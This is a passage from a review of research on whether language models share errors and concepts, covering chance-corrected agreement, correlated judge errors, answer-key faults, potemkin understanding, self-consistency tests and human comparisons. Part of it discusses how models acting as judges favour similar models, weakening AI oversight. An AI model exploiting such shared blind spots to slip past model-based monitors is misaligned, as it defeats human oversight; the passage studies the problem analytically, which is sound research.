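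The main study to use chance-corrected agreement is by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version, called CAPA, uses the probabilities that a model gives to all the options. If one model gives 51 percent to option A and 49 percent to option B, and another gives 49 and 51, the two are almost identical, but a comparison of their top choices would count a disagreement. CAPA has the same form as the corrected score above, with these two quantities:

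observed = average over questions of [p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + …]

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average over questions of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(A) is the probability the first model gives option A, a₁ is the average probability it gives the correct option, and n is the number of options. The observed part is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. If both models in the invented case always put all their probability on one option, the formula gives the same 0.31.

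Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group, using two sets of difficult questions. More accurate models had more similar errors.

The similarity also carried over to a task in which nine models judged other models' written answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. A quirk of the multiple-choice format could not easily explain this.

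The models in both studies are well behind the frontier of 2026. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. The models had to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set that records which response is better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as unrelated judges would be. The correlation was only 0.20 among five small open-weight models and 0.07 between frontier and small models, so the frontier models' shared errors were mostly different from those of the weaker models. However, each pair has only one wrong choice, so any two models that both fail make the same mistake. The study therefore measures only how often models fail together.

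Other measurements also show many shared errors. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no items about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. If the models had equal error rates and their errors were independent, each would have to be wrong about half the time, as if guessing, to produce that many shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. But for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, so very few errors were common to all the models.

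*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation in forecasting than that of the frontier judges. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters give an event a probability of 80 percent and it doesn't happen, they have the same large error, though both forecasts may have been reasonable. A fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same events.

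The pattern that better models share more errors has at least one exception. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored each model on 62 tasks for how far its responses deviated. The weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90, while those of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12. With so few tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could plausibly be between about −0.13 and 0.36. Even the top of that range is far below 0.90, so the trend towards similar errors may depend on the task.

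### Faults in the questions

Agreement above chance is not yet evidence of a common concept, because the random-choice baseline wrongly assumes that all questions are equally hard and all wrong options equally attractive. Suppose a question asks how many high tides a day the moon would cause if it stayed above one spot on Earth. The correct answer is none, and the other options are one, two and four. "Two" is tempting because the real moon causes two. If models that get the question wrong choose "two" 70 percent of the time and each of the other wrong options 15 percent of the time, two unrelated models that both fail would choose the same answer with a probability of 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535.

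If every question had such an option, the 60 percent in the invented case would be only 6.5 points above chance, instead of almost 27. Differences in difficulty could explain most of the rest. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 questions are so easy that both models get them all right, and each model independently fails half of the other 400. Each then gets 800 right, and they fail together on 100, as in the invented case. With the tempting options added, their corrected score is 0.29, almost as high as that of the pair that scored 0.31, though these two models have nothing in common except the questions.

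Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one and that better models may therefore prefer them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly attributes many of the matching errors to an attractive wrong option.

One check is to set the expected rate of agreement separately for each question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this by having every model answer each question five times. For any two models, the expected rate depends on how often the remaining models give the same wrong answer as each other when they get that question wrong. If a pair agrees more often than expected, the two models have something in common beyond the general tendency of models to choose that wrong answer.

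This check works well for finding pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it can hide errors that all models share. If every model had the same odd concept of tides, the remaining models would choose the same odd answer too, and the calculation would count their agreement as part of the baseline. Calling a wrong answer "tempting" also doesn't fully explain the agreement without human answers to the same questions. An answer that attracts both people and models suggests an ordinary misconception, while one that attracts only models would be a reason to look further.

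Two studies tested the role of difficulty more directly. Goel and colleagues rated each question's difficulty by how many models failed it. Similarity between models was about the same at every level, and only slightly higher for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why better models are more alike, though it could still raise the similarity scores of all the models. Hossain and colleagues used their small open-weight models to estimate how hard each pair of responses was. After they adjusted for this, the average correlation between frontier models hardly changed on RewardBench, and it fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on a set of pairs about safety. But the adjustment can only remove what is hard for small models. Since the small models' errors had little in common with those of the frontier models, a pair might be hard for all frontier models for reasons that the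 adjustment misses.

The position of the options can also produce agreement. A model with no clear answer may default to a particular letter, such as "B", and two models with the same default will agree even if they share no understanding of the subject. Rotating the options shows whether the errors follow the letter or the content. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, ran this test on 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the letter, but it depended on a single very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preference is probably a minor cause of agreement among stronger models.

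Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem. If the recorded answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. This matters more for better models, because they have fewer errors of their own. If 4 percent of the recorded answers in a test like RewardBench were wrong, and each judge independently misjudged 4 percent of the pairs, each judge's measured accuracy would be about 92 percent, close to that of the three frontier models. Their measured errors would correlate at about 0.46, even though their real errors were unrelated. The reported correlation was 0.56.

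Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing between 1 and 10 percent of them at random, and the average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the small open-weight models, which were right only about 63 percent of the time, so the test does not settle how much wrong labels affect the correlation among frontier models. On the pairs about safety, the three frontier models contradicted the labels 29 percent of the time, and these "errors" correlated at 0.60. Some of the disagreements may reflect a different standard of safety from that of the people who supplied the labels. The models would then share that standard, but calling it an error assumes that the labels are right.

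Checking the answer key directly is better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did this for Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. Its audit marked the answers to 5.5 percent of the questions as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 percent, so wrong answers in the key were not the main cause of the errors. On the first of the paper's four sets of questions, the errors of two different models were substantially correlated, at 0.59, but much less than those of two runs of the same model, at 0.91.

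Audits should start with the questions on which all models choose the same "wrong" answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a set of over 12,000 that all 37 of its models failed. If the models chose at random, about 23 percent of them would pick the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied evenly between that figure and 100 percent. The models probably lack the knowledge and are guessing on questions where the share is near 23 percent. When nearly all of them choose the same answer, either they have the same misconception or they are right and the key is wrong. Experts could tell which by answering these questions without seeing the key.

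### Causes in the training

Even a real error on a sound question may simply repeat a mistake in the training text. Many websites claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains, so a model might repeat the claim. If a model's developer publishes the training data, researchers can search it for the error. If not, they can write new questions that no website discusses. If all the models call a cousin's daughter a "second cousin" even in an invented family with unusual relationships, they have learned a rule and are not just repeating a sentence, though most people may use the same rule.

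Models may also learn errors from each other. The web now contains a lot of text written by models, and developers sometimes deliberately train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. Among the models that Kim and colleagues compared, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two, but such a high rate looks more like the result of a common origin than of each model making the same mistakes independently.

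Models in the same family have a common origin, which could explain why they make similar errors. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) sorted the mathematical mistakes of Qwen models into types and found much the same mix in a model with 1.5 billion weights as in one with 72 billion. Goel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only models from different developers, but that doesn't rule out distillation between companies or overlap in the text they collected from the web.

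The best check would be to train several models from scratch on texts that do not overlap and see whether they still make the same errors, but this is affordable only for small models. For large ones, researchers could publish a few invented facts with distinctive mistakes and see which later models repeat them. They could also test whether models from before 2022, when there was much less model-written text to learn from, already made the same error. If they did, the models are less likely to have copied it from one another.

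Some errors arise from the way text is split into tokens. If "strawberry" becomes "straw" and "berry", the model receives two numbers and no letters. Many earlier models counted two r's in the word instead of three. Models from different companies could easily share this error, since they all work with tokens. Researchers can test for this cause by writing the word as "s t r a w b e r r y", so that each letter has its own token. If the model then counts correctly, it can recognize and count r's, and the error came from the usual tokens hiding the letters.

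The training objective is another possible cause of shared errors. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argue that a model's strengths and weaknesses depend on its training task (predicting the next word), its training text and its architecture. A model trained this way may lean towards probable text even when probability is irrelevant to the task. One task they discuss is decoding rot-13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. If the original message was "the cat sat on the hat", a model might decode the last word as "mat" because the sentence usually ends that way. Several models could make this mistake without having any concepts in common.

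Researchers can test whether the training objective causes an error by keeping the procedure the same and changing how probable the correct answer is. If models decode common sentences correctly but fail on unusual ones of the same length, the objective is the likely cause. McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode rot-13 at all, even imperfectly. The mistake about the stationary moon might also come from the training objective, because "two high tides a day" is a very common phrase. To test this, a researcher could ask for the water level at each hour, where the phrase doesn't fit. Training that rewards correct answers may have made models less biased towards familiar text, so researchers would have to repeat the test on current models.

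### Similar training as assistants

Companies train their models to be assistants in similar ways, which could also make the models' errors more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises more steeply with accuracy among models that have had this training than among those that have not. In one comparison, the corrected agreement between a Falcon model and a Llama model rose from 0.04 before the training to 0.17 after it. For a second Falcon model, built on a different architecture called Mamba, agreement with the same Llama models rose from 0.02 to 0.07. The different architecture was associated with less overlap, but agreement still increased. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar sets of instructions and answers in this training.

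Not every kind of further training has this effect. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This suggests that learning from preferences does not by itself make models' errors more alike. But they trained only a small set of added weights, and a company's full training of a frontier model could have a different effect.

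The best-known evidence that assistants give similar answers comes from questions with no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and report 25 of them in detail. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each. They then used other software to convert every response into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between two models' responses to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated responses. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

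Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison with unrelated responses exaggerates the similarity, because any two responses to the same request share a topic and format. They therefore compared responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang and colleagues describe unrelated responses as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Some of the effect remained, since pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

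The critics do not dispute that the models favour one metaphor. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the responses compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study collected a usable set of human responses. The preference is also closer to a habit of answering than to a limit on what the models can think of. When the models were asked to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent, averaged over 12 topics and excluding responses that were hard to classify.

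The same check would be useful for errors. If models stop making a mistake when someone asks them to consider an unusual answer, the mistake was probably a default answer. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the uniformity comes from the text the models were first trained on, from later training, or from models learning from each other.

### Which causes leave room for a common concept

Some causes of a shared error rule out a common concept, but others don't. If the answer key was wrong, there was no error to explain. If the models guessed wrong because a question was hard, they share a gap in understanding rather than a concept. If they were wrong because they tend to pick the letter "B", the error has nothing to do with the question's subject.

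Tokens and the next-word objective, by contrast, can produce errors in a model whose concepts are normal, just as a person can misread a word they understand. These errors are therefore not evidence of an unusual concept, though the models might still share an ordinary one.

A model can have a concept that it learned from others, just as children learn most of their concepts from other people. If models learned a misconception from human text and now apply it to new cases, they share a concept, but it is a human one. If they learned it from each other's output, it could be non-human. For example, one model might have formed an odd concept of tides, and others might have picked it up from its answers. They would all have the concept, but it would count as one discovery rather than several, so their agreement would not show that models tend to form it on their own. Similar training as assistants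 might give models a shared standard of what is safe or helpful, or just a habit of answering in similar ways.

A shared error would therefore be a good candidate for a non-human concept if experts confirmed that the models were wrong and people rarely made the same mistake. The error should also persist when researchers reorder the options, change the wording and split the words differently. Above all, it should follow a rule that predicts further errors on questions nobody has written about. Kim, Goel and Hossain and their colleagues each carried out some of these checks, but none carried out all of them. Their results are good evidence that models fail together more often than random choice would produce, but much weaker evidence about why. They also do not show whether the models work alike internally on the questions they fail.

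## Testing whether a model holds a concept consistently

Two models can share a concept only if each of them has it. If a model offers "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and later denies that they are one, it may have no stable concept of slant rhyme. Researchers test for a stable concept using only a model's behaviour, by comparing how it defines the concept, applies it and judges its own examples.

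### Why an exam for people may not work for a model

An exam uses someone's answers to a few questions to judge how they would answer many others. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out when that is justified. It defines a concept as a set of rules for sorting cases, so "haiku" is a concept, but the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth is a fact. Each concept has a set X of relevant pieces of text, such as all the poems that might be haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each piece of text 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Only one interpretation, f⋆, is correct. The set H contains every interpretation that people hold, including mistaken ones.

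By the usual school definition, a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose that people only ever get this wrong in two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. Then a single question is enough to test a person: is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku? Anyone with either wrong idea says yes, so a person who says no must have the right interpretation. That makes the question a keystone, which the paper defines formally as a smallest set S of items for which this holds:

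if f is in H, and f(x) = f⋆(x) for every x in S, then f = f⋆

In practice, a keystone usually needs more than one question, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people's misunderstandings are few and regular enough for a short exam to test their understanding.

Now suppose a model's interpretation is "5-7-5, unless the poem mentions the moon". The model also classifies the 5-8-5 poem as not a haiku, so it passes the exam, but it misclassifies every proper haiku that mentions the moon. Each of those mistakes is called a potemkin, after the sham Potemkin villages. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f⋆ on the whole keystone but differs from it somewhere else.

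The paper's main result is that human exams are valid tests of models if M, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as H. This condition is stricter than necessary. The exams would also work if models made only some of the human mistakes, or if models made strange mistakes that happened to produce wrong answers on the keystone. They fail only if a model can pass with a wrong interpretation in M.

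A genuine potemkin would be good evidence of a non-human misunderstanding, because by definition no person gives that combination of answers. But calling a set of questions a keystone is a claim about people, so it needs evidence from people. The framework also assumes that the model has a single f. A model that accepts a poem as a haiku in one setting and rejects the same poem in another has no single f, so it has neither a right nor a wrong interpretation in this sense.

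### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used definitions as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers counted how often it then went wrong on three tasks:

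- **Classifying.** The model judged whether an example fitted the concept. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from recent poetry competitions, and economics PhD students supplied the games. For the biases, psychologists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generating.** The model wrote an example that also met other conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity".
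- **Editing.** The model changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling a gap in a poem.

The potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (A later version of the paper prints 0.44 for classifying, but the figures for the seven models average 0.55 in both versions.)

The error rate for classifying is on a different scale from the other two. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled this rate to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models were wrong 27.5 percent of the time and right 72.5 percent of the time. The rates for generating and editing are plain error rates, so the models were right about 60 percent of the time on those tasks. Doubling is a reasonable way to compare a score with guessing, but it makes classifying look like the models'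 weakest task when they made the fewest mistakes on it.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then answered no when asked whether the two words rhyme.

Other failures are weaker evidence that a model misunderstands the concept. In game theory, every example that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL generated was wrong. Some of these tasks required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no player can do better without another doing worse. A person who fully understands the idea could still make a mistake in such a table. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares identifying a person's mental state with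 using it to predict what they will do, and points out that applied questions also require other knowledge.

The results for psychological biases suggest a different problem. The models classified only 59 to 69 percent of the Reddit cases correctly, but when they wrote their own examples of the same biases, psychologists rejected at most 27 percent of any model's attempts. It would be odd for a model to produce good examples of a bias it had misunderstood. The labels may partly explain the low scores, since whether an upset person in a Reddit post is "catastrophizing" is a matter of judgement. Each label was the majority view of three psychologists, who could disagree without any of them misunderstanding the bias.

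The most serious gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to a comparison group of people. The paper presents failures that people who understood the concept would not make, but the researchers chose those examples to make that point. People can also memorise a definition without being able to use it, and they often apply an idea unevenly, like the students who drew the right path out of a spiral tube for water but not for a ball. The potemkin rate shows that the models often fail to apply concepts they can define, but without a human error rate, it does not show that people never fail in the same way.

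A definition may also be too weak a keystone. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models can notice when a term is used in the wrong context but cannot reliably judge definitions when the context is right. Mancoridis and colleagues tried longer keystones in a simulation that excluded models that performed no better than chance. After a correct definition alone, models answered all ten further classification questions correctly in 19 percent of cases, and this rose to 40 percent when the keystone also included four correct classifications. A model with 72.5 percent accuracy whose mistakes were spread evenly across concepts would get ten in a row right only about 4 percent of the time. The models therefore probably use some concepts reliably and others badly, which an average over all 32 concepts does not show.

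### Checking a model against its own answers

A model could answer wrongly because its concept is slightly off but stable, or because it applies the concept differently each time. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept. This check needs no answer key, so a model that wrote haiku with 5-8-5 syllables and later accepted them as haiku would score as perfectly coherent.

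Incoherence is the share of cases in which a model contradicted itself, again doubled so that guessing scores 1. The overall score was 0.22, meaning the models contradicted themselves in 11 percent of cases. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, or from 1.5 to 32 percent of cases. The table shows undoubled rates for the seven models that took both tests.

| Model | Examples classified wrongly | Own examples contradicted |
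|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 6.5% |

The paper concludes that the models have conflicting representations of the same idea. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better than the other seven models, whose average incoherence is 0.11, or a contradiction in about one case in 18. The test also shows only that the models' answers conflict, because the researchers did not examine any internal states.

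A model may contradict itself even if its concept is consistent. GPT-4o may have chosen "soft" too quickly and then judged the rhyme correctly. The low scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 fit this explanation, because these reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, which gives them a chance to catch such mistakes.

The researchers built a second, fully automated check. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If it gets the question right, it writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. Finally, it grades all the answers without being told which ones contain the added errors. Overall, about 31 percent of the grades were unexpected, which the researchers doubled to get a reported score of 0.62.

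Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound on potemkins. They argue that if the model rejects its own answer, it made a mistake either in answering or in grading, and either mistake reveals a misunderstanding. The true rate could only be higher, because the check misses wrong answers that the model accepts. But the argument assumes that every mistake reflects a misunderstanding of the concept, and it does not apply well to the deliberately flawed answers. A model that graded everything as correct would miss all the planted errors and score 1, even if its own answers were perfect. The model might also fail to plant a real error and then correctly accept the answer. One correct multiple-choice answer is also a poor keystone, because it could be a guess.

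The two checks, on which higher scores are worse, also rank the models differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash has one of the lower incoherence scores, 0.09, but the highest score on the automated check, 0.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.61 on incoherence and 0.36 on the automated check. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5. With so few models, the negative correlation could be chance, but it gives no reason to think the two checks measure the same weakness.

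### The second cousins

The paper's illustration of the automated check shows why someone has to look at the answers directly. Claude Sonnet 4, which is not among the models in the paper's tables, first answered correctly that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about how two people at a family reunion are related if one person's dad's grandpa and the other person's mom's grandpa were brothers. It correctly answered that they would be third cousins, but marked this answer wrong when grading it.

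The answer was right. The children of two brothers are first cousins, and the brothers' grandchildren are second cousins. Here the grandchildren are the other person's dad and your mom. You and the other person are one generation further down, so you are third cousins, and the brothers' parents are your shared great-great-grandparents.

Mancoridis and colleagues count the case as a potemkin because the model contradicted itself. But the model got both kinship questions right and made its only mistake when grading. People also easily lose count of a generation in problems like this. The example is evidence that the model grades unreliably, and much weaker evidence that it has a strange concept of cousins.

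Suppose a model had a strange but stable concept of cousins and always counted one generation too few. It would call people who share great-grandparents first cousins, and the two people at the reunion second cousins. It would also approve these answers when it graded them, so its incoherence would be 0, and anyone who knew its rule could predict its mistakes. If models from several companies followed this rule and people rarely did, that would support the claim that the models share a non-human concept, or at least a non-human misunderstanding. A model that answers "third cousins" and then rejects that answer doesn't support this claim, because no single rule for cousins produces both responses.

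A model might follow one rule when it answers and another when it grades. It would score as highly incoherent, even though its behaviour would be quite predictable to anyone who knew which task it was doing. Different models could in principle share the same pair of rules, so a high incoherence score makes a single stable concept unlikely but doesn't rule out every kind of shared pattern.

### Looking for stable mistakes

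DeepSeek-R1's handling of psychological biases is the best candidate for a stable mistake in the 2025 data. The model disagreed with the psychologists' labels in 41 percent of the Reddit cases but never contradicted itself about its own examples. This pattern fits a clear concept of each bias that differs from the psychologists', but it also fits an ordinary, vague concept, since the examples that a model makes up are probably much clearer than real posts. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having the model judge the same posts several times, with different wording and in different roles. A clear but different concept would produce the same disagreements each time.

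Qwen2-VL also disagreed with the labels in 41 percent of these cases, but this does not show that the two models have the same concept. There were about 80 judgements per model, so each was wrong on about 33. Those could be the same 33 cases or entirely different ones, and if the errors were independent, the models would share about 13. The paper reports how often each model failed, but not how many failures they shared. The researchers have published their data, so others can count the shared failures. A large overlap would still need to be checked for bad labels and hard questions, like any shared error.

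*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) provides some evidence that stable mistakes are common. It found that errors a model repeats every time it answers a question stay as frequent or become more frequent as models get larger. Inconsistency therefore doesn't explain all of a model's mistakes. But some of these answers may be memorised sentences rather than the result of applying a rule.

### Results from newer models

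*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), the main follow-up, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 491 concepts. In each of its 12 kinds of test, a model produces something and then judges it. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then tries to answer it. Unlike with the incoherence score, a higher score here means more consistency, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

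Two of the tests closely resemble the original check. The average score was 0.89 when models judged their own examples and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. On the older scale these are incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33, which average to 0.22, the same as in 2025. The concepts were different, so this doesn't show that models have made no progress, but the newer models clearly still have the problem. The results also seem to depend a lot on which concepts and tests are used. GPT-4o, which had the worst incoherence score in 2025, was almost perfectly consistent on several of the new tests.

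The contradictions were also repeatable. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five times each, and on average 92 percent of the runs matched the most common result for that test. Coin flips would have matched about 69 percent of the time. Contradictions were only slightly less stable than agreements. This is some evidence that models follow different rules in different roles, rather than no rule.

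A simpler explanation is that a model tends to call anything an example, whatever the concept. This would explain why Mistral Large scored 0.64 on its own examples but −0.44, well below chance, on its own non-examples. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

The researchers also compared consistency with medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for the models' scores on a medical exam. This fits the idea that a model can apply a wrong concept consistently, and it shows that consistency does not guarantee correctness. But the link held only across models. Within a single model, the concepts it used most consistently were not the ones with the most mistakes, so the result does not identify any particular concept that a model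 holds both firmly and wrongly. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, in which models judge answers with deliberately incomplete reasons.

Other studies from 2026 also found a gap between knowing something and applying it. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models in Korean with sets of questions that require the same knowledge but make it increasingly difficult to apply. None of the models did better on the hardest level than on the middle one. Giving the models the relevant knowledge resolved most errors at the middle level, but accuracy at the hardest level then ranged from 63 to 94 percent. Telling the models how to apply the knowledge raised accuracy at that level by another 3 to 15 points. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't explain all the failures, though people also do worse when knowledge is harder to apply.

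*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) compares models with humans, which the potemkin study does not, but it tests a different kind of consistency. It uses 4,118 mathematics questions and the records of about 18,000 students. Some questions are prerequisites for others, as addition is for multiplication. For each question that a student or model answered correctly, the study checked whether they had also answered all its prerequisites correctly. Students had in 72.7 percent of cases, compared with 48.2 percent for the most consistent of eight models and 31.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most consistent model was still more accurate overall than the students, answering 92.5 percent of the questions correctly compared with their 79.6 percent.

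The students may have had an advantage because they answered only some of the questions, while the models answered all of them, with an average of 16 prerequisites each. It is easier to get all of a few questions right than all of 16. Another weakness is that software labeled the skills each question required, and its labels were right for only 79 percent of the questions the researchers checked. On the questions with confirmed labels, however, the gap was about the same, with students at 81.6 percent and the best model at 55.7 percent.

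Cui and colleagues also tested whether the models share a structure of their own. If they did, a stronger model should get right nearly everything that a weaker one does. The overlap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini was only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. Groups of students overlapped almost completely, but the researchers averaged the results within each group, which removes individual quirks. The open-weight models overlapped more with one another, which the researchers attribute to shared training text.

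The low score for the two closed models is evidence against a common order in which models master mathematics, but their failures could still be related. Each model was wrong on about 15 percent of the questions, and an overlap of 0.38 implies that both were wrong on about 7 percent. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 2.4 percent. Some questions are harder than others, which could account for much of the difference.

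## Comparing models with people on the same concepts

To tell whether a mistake that models share is also a human one, researchers have to give people and models the same task.

### Why the comparison needs three figures

The comparison uses three figures: how closely models agree with each other, how closely they agree with people, and how closely people agree with each other. Most studies measure agreement by correlation, where 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

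Testing whether models share an understanding that differs from people's requires comparing models with people, people with each other, and models with each other. Suppose people and models rate the fairness of 100 ways to split an inheritance, and the models' ratings correlate with people's at 0.3. If two people's ratings also correlate at only 0.3, a model is as close to a person as another person would be. If people's ratings correlate with each other at 0.9, the models do differ from people, but they differ in the same way only if their ratings also correlate strongly with each other. If all three correlations are 0.9, the models share the understanding that people have.

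Some claims that models resemble people are made without comparing the two directly. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues had 12 models rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524. The larger models tended to treat years as more alike the further they were from about 2025. This resembles the Weber–Fechner law of human perception, which explains why it is easier to tell one kilogram from two than 21 from 22. But the researchers compared the models' ratings with formulas, not with people's ratings of the same years. People might find 1914 and 1939 very similar for reasons unrelated to their distance from the present.

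### What comes to mind for an abstract word

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, made all three comparisons for abstract concepts. They used property generation, in which people or models list what comes to mind for a word, and repeated two experiments that psychologists had run on people. Their 21 models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, along with open-weight models with as few as 4 billion weights.

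The first experiment, from Harpaintner and colleagues (2018), used 293 abstract nouns. A model listed four properties of each noun as spontaneously as possible. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun", which each illustrate one of the four categories. A hug is something people can sense or do, friends are social, and joy is an internal state. The sun is linked to sympathy only symbolically, so it counts as a verbal association, a category that also includes other abstract words.

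The second experiment, from Kelly and colleagues (2024), used 236 abstract words, half of them for emotions. For each word, the model gave five clues to help a partner guess it. The experiment's categories were the kind of thing the word names, the thing's properties, the situations it occurs in, and what people think or feel about it. Each model normally did each experiment ten times.

Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the share of answers to each word that fell into each category. For each category, they correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words, then averaged the four correlations. This measures whether the same words bring up the same kinds of answer in models and people, regardless of how often each kind comes up overall. Suppose people name feelings in 60 percent of their answers for "grief", 40 percent for "hope" and 10 percent for "theory", while a model does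 so in 30, 20 and 5 percent. The correlation is 1, even though the model names feelings half as often.

The models gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did, while their totals for sensory and social answers were closer to people's. The correlations were also low, as the table shows. Its last row gives the human ceiling, an estimate of how well one group of people would match another group of the same size.

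| | 293 abstract words | 236 abstract words | 119 concrete words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Best of the 21 models | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Human ceiling | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

(The main text of the paper puts the best result on the 236 words at about 0.33, but the full results list Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 0.361.)

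The three frontier models in the table correlated substantially more with each other than with people in both experiments. Because these models come from different companies, Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that current models share a way of handling abstract concepts that differs from the human one. Of the behavioural studies discussed so far, this one comes closest to the claim that models share a non-human understanding.

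Larger models did no better. On the 293 words, Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Qwen3 8B practically tied for the best score. OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights scored 0.20, and the one with 20 billion scored 0.30.

### Whether the models lack the knowledge or don't bring it up

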